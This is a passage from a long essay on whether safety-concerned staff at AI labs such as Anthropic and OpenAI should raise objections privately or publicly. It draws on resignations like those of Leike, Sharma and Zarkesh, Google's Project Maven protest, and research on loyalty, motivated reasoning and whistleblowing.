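AI researchers have better options than those officials did, because several employers want the same skills. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI publicly in May 2024 and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Someone who leaves Anthropic in protest is in a harder position, since no other frontier lab has a better reputation for safety. She could work for a non-profit, a university or a government institute, but she would have much less say there over how labs train frontier models.

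*Internal vs. External Whistleblowers* (1998), by Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus, analyzes 33 cases in which employers wrongfully fired people who had reported wrongdoing inside or outside the organization. Those who reported it outside tended to be more effective in changing what the organization did than those who reported it inside. They also suffered more extensive retaliation, had worked there for less time, and had stronger evidence of wrongdoing.

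The stronger evidence could explain much of their success. More importantly, all 33 people in the study had lost their jobs, so it could not have included an employee who privately persuaded her manager to fix a problem and then went back to work. The study therefore shows what tends to happen when an employee's relationship with the employer has already broken down, but it can't show whether quiet objections usually work.

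The results apply best to an AI employee who has documents showing that her lab broke the law or its own rules, and whose managers have already turned against her. They apply less well to an employee who thinks a lawful decision was reckless, because she may have no regulator to report it to and her evidence may be a technical judgment that her colleagues dispute.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 a protest by AI staff did make Google give up a military contract. Under Project Maven, the company was helping the US military use AI to analyze drone footage. Employees objected internally, and several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. The New York Times published the letter in April, and about a dozen employees resigned over the contract. In early June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not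 renew the contract. A few days later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

Giving up the Project Maven contract cost Google more than rewriting a clause in a severance agreement would cost a lab. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, but it could have led to much larger ones. The protesters also didn't need the leaders' trust, because Google needed thousands of engineers to keep working for it and many of them had signed the protest letter. A single researcher at a lab seen as safer doesn't have that leverage, however well she argues.

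The publicity and the signatures came together, so the number of people who signed may have mattered more than the publicity. The victory was also limited in other ways, since Google kept doing other work for the military and Palantir took on Maven work, which allowed the program to continue. Karnofsky's point that rivals take up the work a careful company drops fits this case well.

Google removed its promise about weapons in February 2025, so when Alex Turner objected to wider military use of Google's models in 2026, staff could no longer point to it. Staff who win a commitment this way may need to be just as organized several years later to keep it.

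### Leike and Sharma

Leike had much of the inside influence that advocates of restraint want staff to protect. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

When he left the following May, Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it the promised share.

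By his own account, Leike kept arguing, so he didn't fall into Thomson's trap. He had a senior job and a public promise to point to, but he still couldn't get what his team needed. An employee with a less senior job or a weaker promise has reason to doubt that her influence would be enough for a costly request.

Zoë Hitzig, another OpenAI researcher, left in February 2026 over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her as saying she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create. She had come to think OpenAI was no longer asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

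The researcher in that headline is Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team and resigned the same week. His letter to colleagues is much warmer than Leike's posts. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, written as mrinank, he praised his colleagues' sincerity and kindness and said he had achieved what he wanted there. But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

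He gave no example. In a footnote, he wrote that he had discussed it in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him, so readers can't tell whether he meant a dangerous decision or the ordinary frustrations of working at a fast-growing company. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause about two weeks after his last day, but nothing in the letter connects his departure to that.

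The letter is also evidence that a quiet insider can get things done. Sharma listed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which he helped develop and put into Anthropic's products, and one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He was especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency. Most of this was what the company had hired him to do, though, so it is better evidence of the value of safety work at Anthropic than of whether he could win an argument against its leaders.

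### Ivan Vendrov's first months at Anthropic

A junior employee's influence can also be too small to be worth staying quiet to protect. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023, when it had about forty people. He had understood that he could help decide how to deploy AI for the public good, but by November he had found that most of the decisions had already been made. The company was pursuing uses such as automating customer support to bring in revenue and raise money for bigger models.

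He had doubts about this, and about whether Anthropic's alignment research would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", and he couldn't win any of the arguments. He told himself that he was too fond of grand theories. As he put it, "I swallow my doubts." When he complained to his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager told him to work longer hours to fit them in.

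Vendrov went quiet because he kept losing arguments and thought the fault might be his. He doesn't say he was saving his influence for later. The fault may have been his, since leaders who listen to a bad idea should still reject it. But a new employee who always gets a thoughtful answer can easily believe they have influence even when they have changed nothing.

He warns readers not to treat his memories as a description of Anthropic in general. He was reconstructing conversations from more than three years earlier, and emotional moments were the easiest to remember. He also chose these memories partly because sharing them didn't violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, which left out much of what would show whether his doubts were sound.

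In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) proposes that people at Anthropic generally do whatever increases its power, as long as this doesn't make them look like the bad guys to others or to themselves. He accepts that they have made serious sacrifices to keep that self-image. If he is right, staff should have more success by showing that a decision contradicts what Anthropic says about itself than by arguing that it is risky. That would fit how the company responded to criticism of its secret non-disparagement agreements.

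Vendrov also recalls that Anthropic's policy staff wanted to be the US government's most trusted adviser. A company with that aim faces the same problem as an employee who stays quiet to keep influence, because it may withhold things from officials for fear of losing their trust. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it has sometimes been willing to lose that trust.

### Reports of internal debate in late 2026

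By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing with their leaders about safety, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews and summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). Employees feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to ever release safely, and had started to suspect that their leaders were too focused on winning to care. Some wanted all new training to stop. Others were confident that people would always be able to control the models.

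So at least some employees who seem silent from outside do speak up at work. It is harder to tell whether they change anything. About a week after the Axios report, Amodei disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next main training run. Worried staff may have pushed for the delay, or the leaders may have decided on it themselves. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, credits Anthropic with this delay and with moving researchers to safety work, but remembers that any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind had to meet a high bar.

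The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Anthropic's culture. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), people at the company treat several of Amodei's beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's progress. One former employee described a pervasive attitude that "it's responsible to acquire more power" because Anthropic would use it responsibly. Former employees said recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs.

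Staff who share these beliefs can probably get a fair hearing when they object to a particular safeguard. But an employee who thinks Anthropic shouldn't try to stay ahead disputes the premise her colleagues use to judge every other proposal, and she may have been less likely to pass the interview.

Former employees who spoke to the Post did so anonymously to avoid retaliation from Anthropic. Their fear doesn't prove the company would retaliate, but it does mean that speaking openly can feel risky even after someone has left. Some current staff have spoken under their own names, however, including the two who publicly backed much of Coxon's warning. Amodei mostly agreed with the warning too, so their support was a fairly mild test of whether leaders tolerate dissent.

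Growth may also reduce the influence that employees have been saving. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. Most early employees came from the AI safety community. When the company had forty people, an employee could expect the founders to know her views, but she would now be one of more than 5,000. She may have more influence than before if she has risen to a senior position. Otherwise, she has probably lost some with each year of waiting.

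### Decisions that insiders changed quietly

The best example of quiet influence comes from Amodei's time at OpenAI. In 2019 his safety team worried that GPT-3, which the company had not yet begun to train, might be AGI. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. The Information described the episode in an August 2026 profile of Amodei, which 凤凰网 (2026) translated into Chinese as *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*.

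The team held up a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, a bigger achievement than most public critics of AI labs can claim. The team was wrong about GPT-3, which was nowhere near AGI, and Microsoft invested in the end. But it used its inside influence on a commercially important decision without having to embarrass OpenAI in public.

Amodei had other successes of this kind. According to 赵's *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, he began pushing in 2018 for OpenAI to check its research, before publishing, for information that others could misuse. OpenAI had promised openness, and many colleagues found this close to paranoid. A former executive later compared the safety team to a group of priests. Amodei had more power than most people who worry about safety because he also led important research, but even he eventually left to start a competitor.

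Staff at Anthropic have also changed the company's decisions, as Karnofsky did with the safety framework. Samin and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about whether employees' objections improved its position on SB 1047, and an outsider would need to see the internal discussions to know which of them is right.

Keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't always protect the person who makes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and shared it with some board members. He says he received a formal warning for this, and that OpenAI cited the memo when it fired him in April 2024. OpenAI said he had leaked information, and denied firing him for raising concerns. If his account is accurate, avoiding the press was not enough to keep the leaders' trust.

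### Why quiet successes are hard to count

A lab has little reason to announce that its staff talked it out of a dangerous plan, because it would have to admit that it had considered the plan and might have to reveal confidential details of a model or a contract. The employee usually can't announce it either. Even if her contract allowed it, boasting about winning the argument would probably make it harder to win the next one.

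Suppose that in one year a lab's staff privately raise 50 serious objections and win 10, while critics publish 20 and win 5. The private objections succeed slightly less often (20% versus 25%) but prevent twice as many mistakes. If outsiders hear about only one of the ten private successes, they will count five wins for public criticism and one for private persuasion. These numbers are invented, but any comparison based on published cases will undercount private successes in the same way.

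The accounts of former employees are also unrepresentative. Someone who left because she felt ignored has a reason to write about it, while a colleague who keeps winning arguments is still employed and bound by confidentiality. Leike, Sharma and Vendrov can tell us that staff sometimes lose influence, but three people who left can't show how often this happens.

But quiet failures are hidden too. In the example, outsiders wouldn't hear about most of the 40 private objections that the lab rejected, or about any objections that staff never raised because they were saving their influence. Nobody can correct for the missing successes just by assuming there are many.

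A lab could make the comparison fairer by publishing how many safety objections its staff had raised and how many had changed a decision, without describing the objections. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check those figures if the company let them see the relevant discussions. In the meantime, an employee can keep the same count of her own objections, and also record which ones she saved for later and what became of them.

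## Whether loyal staff can judge their own reasons for silence

An employee can sincerely believe that she keeps an objection private for the sake of the mission and still be wrong about her motives. Motivated reasoning, which is steered towards the conclusion a person wants, feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. Her motives don't change how her silence affects the risk of a catastrophe, but they may distort her estimate of that effect.

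Even a small distortion could change the engineer's decision. In the earlier numerical example, silence was the safer choice only if the gap in danger between the labs was above 3.9 percentage points. If loyalty made her see a 3.8-point gap as 5 points, she would stay quiet when she should have spoken, even though her arithmetic was correct.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about the end of August 2026, first training models to use computers and later leading an internal infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In an open letter to his former colleagues, updated on December 1, he describes how a sincere wish to do good can bias the people who have it.

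The process starts from the belief, which may well be true, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. If it is, then keeping it ahead is altruistic, and a compromise on safety that keeps it ahead can look altruistic too. Zarkesh uses this to explain how the company's strategy changed. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing towards AI that improves itself was desirable.

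The same belief affects how staff see other labs. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so any good news about OpenAI weakens that justification. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a constant incentive to think badly of its competitors' intentions, especially Altman's. He felt that incentive himself as he saw other labs come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, because it became harder not to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse. He was already questioning the company's impact while he worked there, but he writes that he didn't realize how much his own reasoning was motivated until he left.

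Zarkesh's main example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Labs guard these figures closely because competitors could use them to see how fast a lab's models are improving. He calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and thinks it could help the labs agree on how to slow down together. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), he complained that Amodei gave the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, which he found very dismissive. But he accepts that OpenAI may favor this measure because a slowdown based on it would suit OpenAI.

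A person can have an incentive to distrust OpenAI and still be right to distrust it. The company dropped its charter's promise to help a careful rival, and it once threatened the equity of departing staff who wouldn't sign away their right to criticize it. Zarkesh himself says Anthropic's distrust has historical causes. His argument casts more doubt on whether an employee would notice if OpenAI improved than on whether her distrust is justified now. If she misses the improvement, she will overestimate the safety gap between the two companies and keep protecting Anthropic for a reason that no longer holds.

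Zarkesh believes the founders of Anthropic, his former employer, were sincere and that Amodei is driven by an immense care for the world. He also credits the company for its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to raise awareness of the risks. His account of bias is more worrying because he found it in people he still regards as intelligent and well-intentioned. Such people may also be worse at spotting each other's biases when they share them. IT之家 reports that while he was at Anthropic he had described its culture as a "hive mind", but hadn't realized that its distrust of other labs might be turning important potential partners into enemies.

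### Money, friendship and access

Brangus, a blogger who thinks people overrate Anthropic by comparing it only with other labs, lists less flattering influences on employees' judgment. Many employees earn millions of dollars and own stock worth millions more. They have also made close friends at the company, and Brangus has the impression that colleagues frown on anyone who is openly very critical of it. In that position, it would be hard to decide to quit for moral reasons, or to believe that you and all your friends are mostly making the world worse.

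Brangus thinks selling out usually feels like working on the mission with your friends and being practical about it, and rarely like taking a bribe. If so, an employee could sell out without ever choosing money over safety, so finding no such choice in her past doesn't clear her.

Giving the money away doesn't solve the problem either. An engineer who has pledged half of her shares to charity may feel she has no selfish reason to protect the share price, but a fall would still hurt causes she cares about. Hatfield-Dodds seems to have foreseen this, since his resolution to disregard his pay also covers his pledged donations.

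Landymore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* that Amodei is concerned that new hires aren't joining for the mission. The headline is much harsher than the concern, which the head of any fast-growing, high-paying company might have. But if he is right, the company now has more people who would keep quiet for ordinary reasons and could say they were doing it for the mission.

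People outside the labs have mixed motives too. According to Dan Hendrycks, the groups that agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but wouldn't sign it feared for their relationships or funding. The safety researchers who told Brangus that they go easy on labs also wanted to protect a relationship.

Neither Hendrycks nor Brangus names anyone. This protects the people described from the harm they were trying to avoid, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether there were a few such groups or many. Hendrycks also had a reason to make support for his statement look wider than the list of signatories showed. Still, both reports are plausible, because the people described had little to gain by admitting to such a motive.

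The wish to keep access to a lab's models is harder to classify than the fear of losing money. Researchers who need that access may correctly think that their research reduces the risk of a catastrophe and that annoying the lab would end the research. Their silence then serves the mission indirectly, but it also serves their careers, and they would stay silent even if they cared only about their careers.

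### Leaving the judgment to leaders

Some staff stay quiet because they don't trust their own judgment. In 2024, when Neel Nanda spoke publicly about his time at Anthropic, a reader on LessWrong asked how much he had known about its policy work. He answered that he had heard bits of gossip. He said he had been somewhat sad to see Amodei and Jack Clark say, as he understood them, that it was too early to regulate AI, but policy wasn't his area and he wasn't confident in his reaction.

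Another reader thought this attitude was reasonable for any one researcher but worrying if all of them shared it. Many people had trusted Anthropic partly because they expected its technical staff to protest or quit if it behaved badly. If those staff notice something disappointing about its lobbying but tell themselves that policy is complicated, they aren't providing the check that outsiders rely on.

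Staff can defer in this way without wanting to protect the company. A researcher who knows nothing about legislation is probably right to give Clark's opinion more weight than her own. But she could ask him to explain it, or ask policy experts who don't work for Anthropic. The reader urged technical staff to do more of this.

Asking leaders to explain a decision helps staff judge it only if a bad decision would be harder to explain than a good one. In a discussion of Mikhail Samin's charges against Anthropic, one participant pointed out that leaders had probably given staff a sensible reason for each of the decisions he criticized. Staff would hear sensible reasons whether the leaders were still serving the mission or had drifted from it and were good at persuasion.

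Suppose an employee is 70% confident that the leaders are still faithful to the mission. She thinks faithful leaders would have a convincing explanation for a surprising decision 90% of the time, and leaders who had drifted would have one 80% of the time. After hearing a convincing explanation, she should be about 72% confident:

0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.72

These numbers are invented, but if she comes out of the meeting feeling completely reassured, she has probably given the explanation too much weight.

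Another participant in the discussion thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff, partly because the company employs so many people who left OpenAI in protest. He found it much more plausible that well-meaning leaders held biased beliefs, or reported things selectively without feeling that this was deception. Samin agreed that this was closer to his view. Staff would also find this harder to detect than deliberate deception, because leaders who have persuaded themselves will look sincere.

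### Loyal employees and misconduct

Psychologists have studied whether committed members of a group protect it or criticize it, though not at AI labs. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts by employees that benefit their employer. They expected employees who identified strongly with the organization to be more willing to act this way. In two field studies, they found this among employees who also believed strongly that people should repay good treatment.

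John Bingham, one of the three, said in KSL's *Professor* that "very conscientious employees, people who are pleasers" were much more likely to do unethical things and justify them, because they believed in their company. He told BYU News that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was a classic example of a "high-mission, strong-values organization". These remarks go further than the studies, which measured identification and beliefs about reciprocity. But a lab that treats its staff well and shares their values would attract many of the people Umphress and her colleagues were worried about.

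Keeping quiet about a mistake is usually less serious than the misconduct they had in mind. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, studied something closer to it, the decision to report another person's wrongdoing. They ran five studies with online workers:

| Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | Measured whether people valued fairness over loyalty, then asked how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing | People who preferred fairness were more willing to report (correlation 0.28) |
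| 142 | Had people write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, then asked about the same offenses | Average willingness of 4.98 out of 7 after fairness essays and 4.47 after loyalty essays (*d* = 0.47) |
| 151 | Repeated the experiment, presenting the essays and the questions as separate studies | 4.67 against 4.30 (*d* = 0.36) |
| 135 | Asked people to recall a time when they did, or did not, report someone they knew | Those who reported rated fairness the stronger motive; those who did not rated loyalty stronger |
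| 157 | Had people write about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then showed them another worker's careless work | Fairness writers were more willing to report the worker (4.36 against 3.72, *d* = 0.37) |

The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and these effects are small to medium. A few minutes of writing produced them. In the two experiments about hypothetical offenses, the essays had the largest effect when the offender was a relative or close friend and almost none when the offender was a stranger, which fits Brangus's concern about friendships at work.

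However, only the last study let people report somebody during the study itself, and that person didn't exist. The researchers also mostly measured fairness and loyalty as a choice between the two. In the first study, how much people valued loyalty did not by itself predict whether they would report.

Dungan, Young and Waytz later used a much larger sample. Their 2019 paper, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey that 42,020 US federal employees answered. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. The paper compared 1,312 who did not report it with 1,764 who reported it to someone who could act. Only 359 of those who reported it went outside the agency, for example to a union, a member of Congress or the news media.

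The study's measure of loyalty included a worry that staff at a safer lab would recognize, that reporting might harm the organization's reputation. For each additional point on this four-point scale, the odds that an employee had reported the wrongdoing were about 12% lower. For an employee with an average chance of reporting, that would mean a fall from 57% to about 54%. Concern for people outside the organization had a larger effect in the other direction, raising the odds by 32% per point. The link between loyalty and reporting became statistically marginal once the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

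The survey also illustrates how hard it is to learn people's real reasons by asking them. Employees answered after they had decided whether to report, so someone who kept quiet out of fear may have preferred to say she was protecting her agency. Dungan's team ran a second study with 150 people from many professions, who knew only that they were filling in a workplace survey. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, the results were similar, and participants were consistently poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others mattered, while expecting features of the organization to matter much more than they did. If people underestimate how much loyalty affects such decisions in general, they may well underestimate how much it affects their own.

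### Committed members who dissent

Other research suggests that commitment makes people more willing to speak up. In a 2009 study, Dominic Packer found that strongly committed members who privately thought something was bad for their group would say so whether or not they expected others to agree. People often stay silent to avoid the social consequences of dissent, but these members seemed willing to accept them.

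Packer and Alison Chasteen followed this with four studies. In the first, strongly committed members who remembered disagreeing with their groups said they had done it for the group's sake. In two experiments, such members were willing to dissent after thinking about how one of the group's norms could harm the group, but not after thinking about how the same norm could harm individuals. The same pattern appeared in the fourth study, in opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room.

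Packer also contributed to *To dissent and protect*, which tested whether fear for a group's future produces the same effect. Republicans who disagreed with their party's usual position were more willing to say so if they identified strongly with the party, but only when that position made people worry about the party's future. An employee should therefore be more likely to speak up if she thinks a decision will ruin Anthropic than if she thinks it will only be unpleasant for her team.

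A person can be quick to criticize a group to its members and still defend it to everyone else, so findings about commitment that seem to conflict may be compatible. Packer found that commitment made people more willing to tell their group it was wrong, while Umphress and colleagues found that it made some employees more willing to do wrong for their company. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harm that strong identification can do, includes suppressed dissent among the dangers.

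### Who is listening

In 2005 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues published experiments in which people reacted to someone who criticized their own group. When the critic spoke to outsiders instead of fellow members, people thought the critic had chosen the wrong audience, felt more negatively about the criticism, thought worse of the critic's personality and believed the criticism did the group more damage. *Keeping it to Ourselves*, another study from that year, also found that people rated such critics less favorably when they spoke to outsiders.

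These experiments measured listeners' reactions, not a critic's decision about whether to speak. *On not airing our dirty laundry* (2014), a later paper by Packer, connects the two. Its subtitle, as listed in the academic database Exaly, gives the finding: "intergroup contexts suppress ingroup criticism among strongly identified group members." The people most willing to criticize a group among themselves may therefore be the first to stop when another group is involved.

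Secrecy may also matter. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2019) asked members of political parties about a fellow member's wrongdoing. When it was still private, they were reluctant to report it publicly, presumably to protect the party's reputation. People who felt responsible for the party were especially reluctant, including some to whom the researchers had assigned a position of responsibility. Those whose identity was most bound up with the party were even willing to consider tampering with evidence. A senior employee at a lab may feel the same reluctance when she knows about a lapse that isn't yet public.

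Several Anthropic employees have described vigorous argument at work and restraint outside, which the difference in audience could explain. An employee would behave this way if she had carefully estimated how rivals would use her words, but also if she simply disliked criticizing friends in front of strangers, as a member of a political party, a church or a football club might. Being outspoken in meetings is good evidence that she cares about safety, but it doesn't show that concern for the mission keeps her quiet in public.

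Insiders may also become less persuasive when a company is under attack. People usually accept criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which this advantage disappeared when people felt their group was threatened. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in disputes with the Pentagon, the White House and safety campaigners, so a quiet employee who was counting on a sympathetic hearing may have had less influence that year than she thought.

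The answer may also depend on which group a person has in mind. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) describe whistleblowing as a choice between loyalties to narrower and wider groups. They suggest that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to could remove some psychological barriers to speaking up. Waytz and colleagues similarly proposed presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Loyalty to a lab and loyalty to its mission differ in much the same way. But the reminder may work poorly at a company whose staff already believe they serve humanity by helping it win, because thinking about humanity would give them another reason to be loyal to the lab.

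### Checks a person could apply

The most obvious check is to imagine that a rival had done the same thing, for example that OpenAI had been the one to drop an implied promise to pause, in the same words and for the same stated reasons. Many people would notice at once that they reacted differently. But the check is easy to misuse, because the argument for silence also supports treating the labs differently. Someone who thinks Anthropic is safer has a consistent reason to criticize OpenAI in public and Anthropic in private.

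She can avoid this problem by judging how bad the decision was separately from whether to publish an objection to it. Apart from real differences in the circumstances, only the second judgment should depend on which lab made the decision. If she thinks the change was reckless at OpenAI but sensible flexibility at Anthropic, loyalty has probably affected her view of the facts. If she thinks it was equally bad at both and keeps quiet only about Anthropic, her silence is at least consistent with the reason she gives for it.

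She can then check whether she has raised the objection privately at work. A recruiter or lobbyist can't easily quote a memo that only her manager has read, so worrying about giving them material shouldn't stop her from writing one. If she hasn't raised the objection privately either, something else is stopping her. She may want to save her influence, which carries the risk of never using it, or she may be afraid.

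Another warning sign is a conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it change. An employee might first say that criticism would drive away recruits. When a friend points out that nobody has documented this, she says that opponents of regulation would exploit the criticism. When that also looks doubtful, she says she would lose her influence. Each reason could be sound, and she may honestly believe all three. But losing one should make her somewhat more willing to speak, and if it never does, her silence may not depend on any of them.

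Zarkesh's account suggests a way to check how she judges rivals. Before the next news arrives, she could write down what OpenAI would have to do to convince her that it had become more careful, such as giving evaluators full access or delaying a model when the delay would hurt the company. If OpenAI then does what she wrote down and she finds a new reason to dismiss it, that would suggest she is biased against OpenAI. She could also write down what she would expect to see if Anthropic's leaders had drifted from the mission.

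Loyal staff may also overestimate the trouble they would face for speaking. Kellogg Insight's *Bucking the Party Line May Not Be as Perilous as People Think* describes research which found that people greatly overestimated the backlash for departing from their political party's usual position. Those who expected more backlash were more likely to say they had stayed silent. An Anthropic employee could compare her fears with what happened to colleagues like Ethan Perez, who publicly said that the company's letter to Congress contained a mistake. The comparison with party politics has limits, because a party can't usually fire its supporters, while OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner after he sent its board a memo about security.

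Finally, she could ask someone else. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh urged his former colleagues to get out of the company and talk to other people in the industry. A friend who owns no Anthropic shares and doesn't work for a rival would be a better judge than her teammates or a competitor's staff.

An employee who applies these checks to herself is relying on the same judgment that is in doubt, so passing them is only weak evidence of good faith. Failing one is more informative, because she had good reason to want to pass.

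### Critics have motives too

People who attack a lab can deceive themselves as easily as people who protect it. Someone who has resigned needs to believe that resigning was right, and Zarkesh says his conviction grew during hundreds of conversations after he left. Many were with employees of other labs, who had their own reasons to persuade him that their companies were better than he had thought. He may have picked up some of their biases while escaping those of his former colleagues.

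Critics can also gain from speaking. A campaign group may attract donors, a blogger may attract readers, and an AI founder who signs a statement against Anthropic may hire someone the statement deters from joining Anthropic. Dungan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that whistleblowers may seek some benefit for themselves in nearly half of all cases. Someone can seek a benefit and still have a moral motive, just as an employee can own shares and sincerely believe in the mission. Dungan and colleagues' own results suggest that concern for others is one of the main differences between people who report wrongdoing and people who don't.

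Safety campaigners also face pressure to conform within their group. A researcher who thinks Anthropic handled something well may keep that to herself when her friends are all condemning the company. She too would be withholding an honest opinion out of loyalty, but her silence would mislead outsiders by making Anthropic look worse rather than better.

With small changes, most of the checks also work on critics. A critic who dismissed Anthropic's delayed training run as publicity should be able to say what kind of delay would have impressed her. If she condemned the company both for leaving its promise to pause vague and for dropping it, she could ask whether she would have praised anything it did with the promise short of pausing. If every new fact about Anthropic makes her think worse of it, she has the same problem as an employee who can explain away every fact about OpenAI.

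Motives matter most when readers have to take someone's word for something, such as a remembered conversation or a confidential reason for a decision, and much less when anyone can check the claim. Zach Stein-Perlman might have listed Anthropic's missing bug bounty out of concern for humanity or irritation with the company, but either way Anthropic had promised one and hadn't yet set it up.
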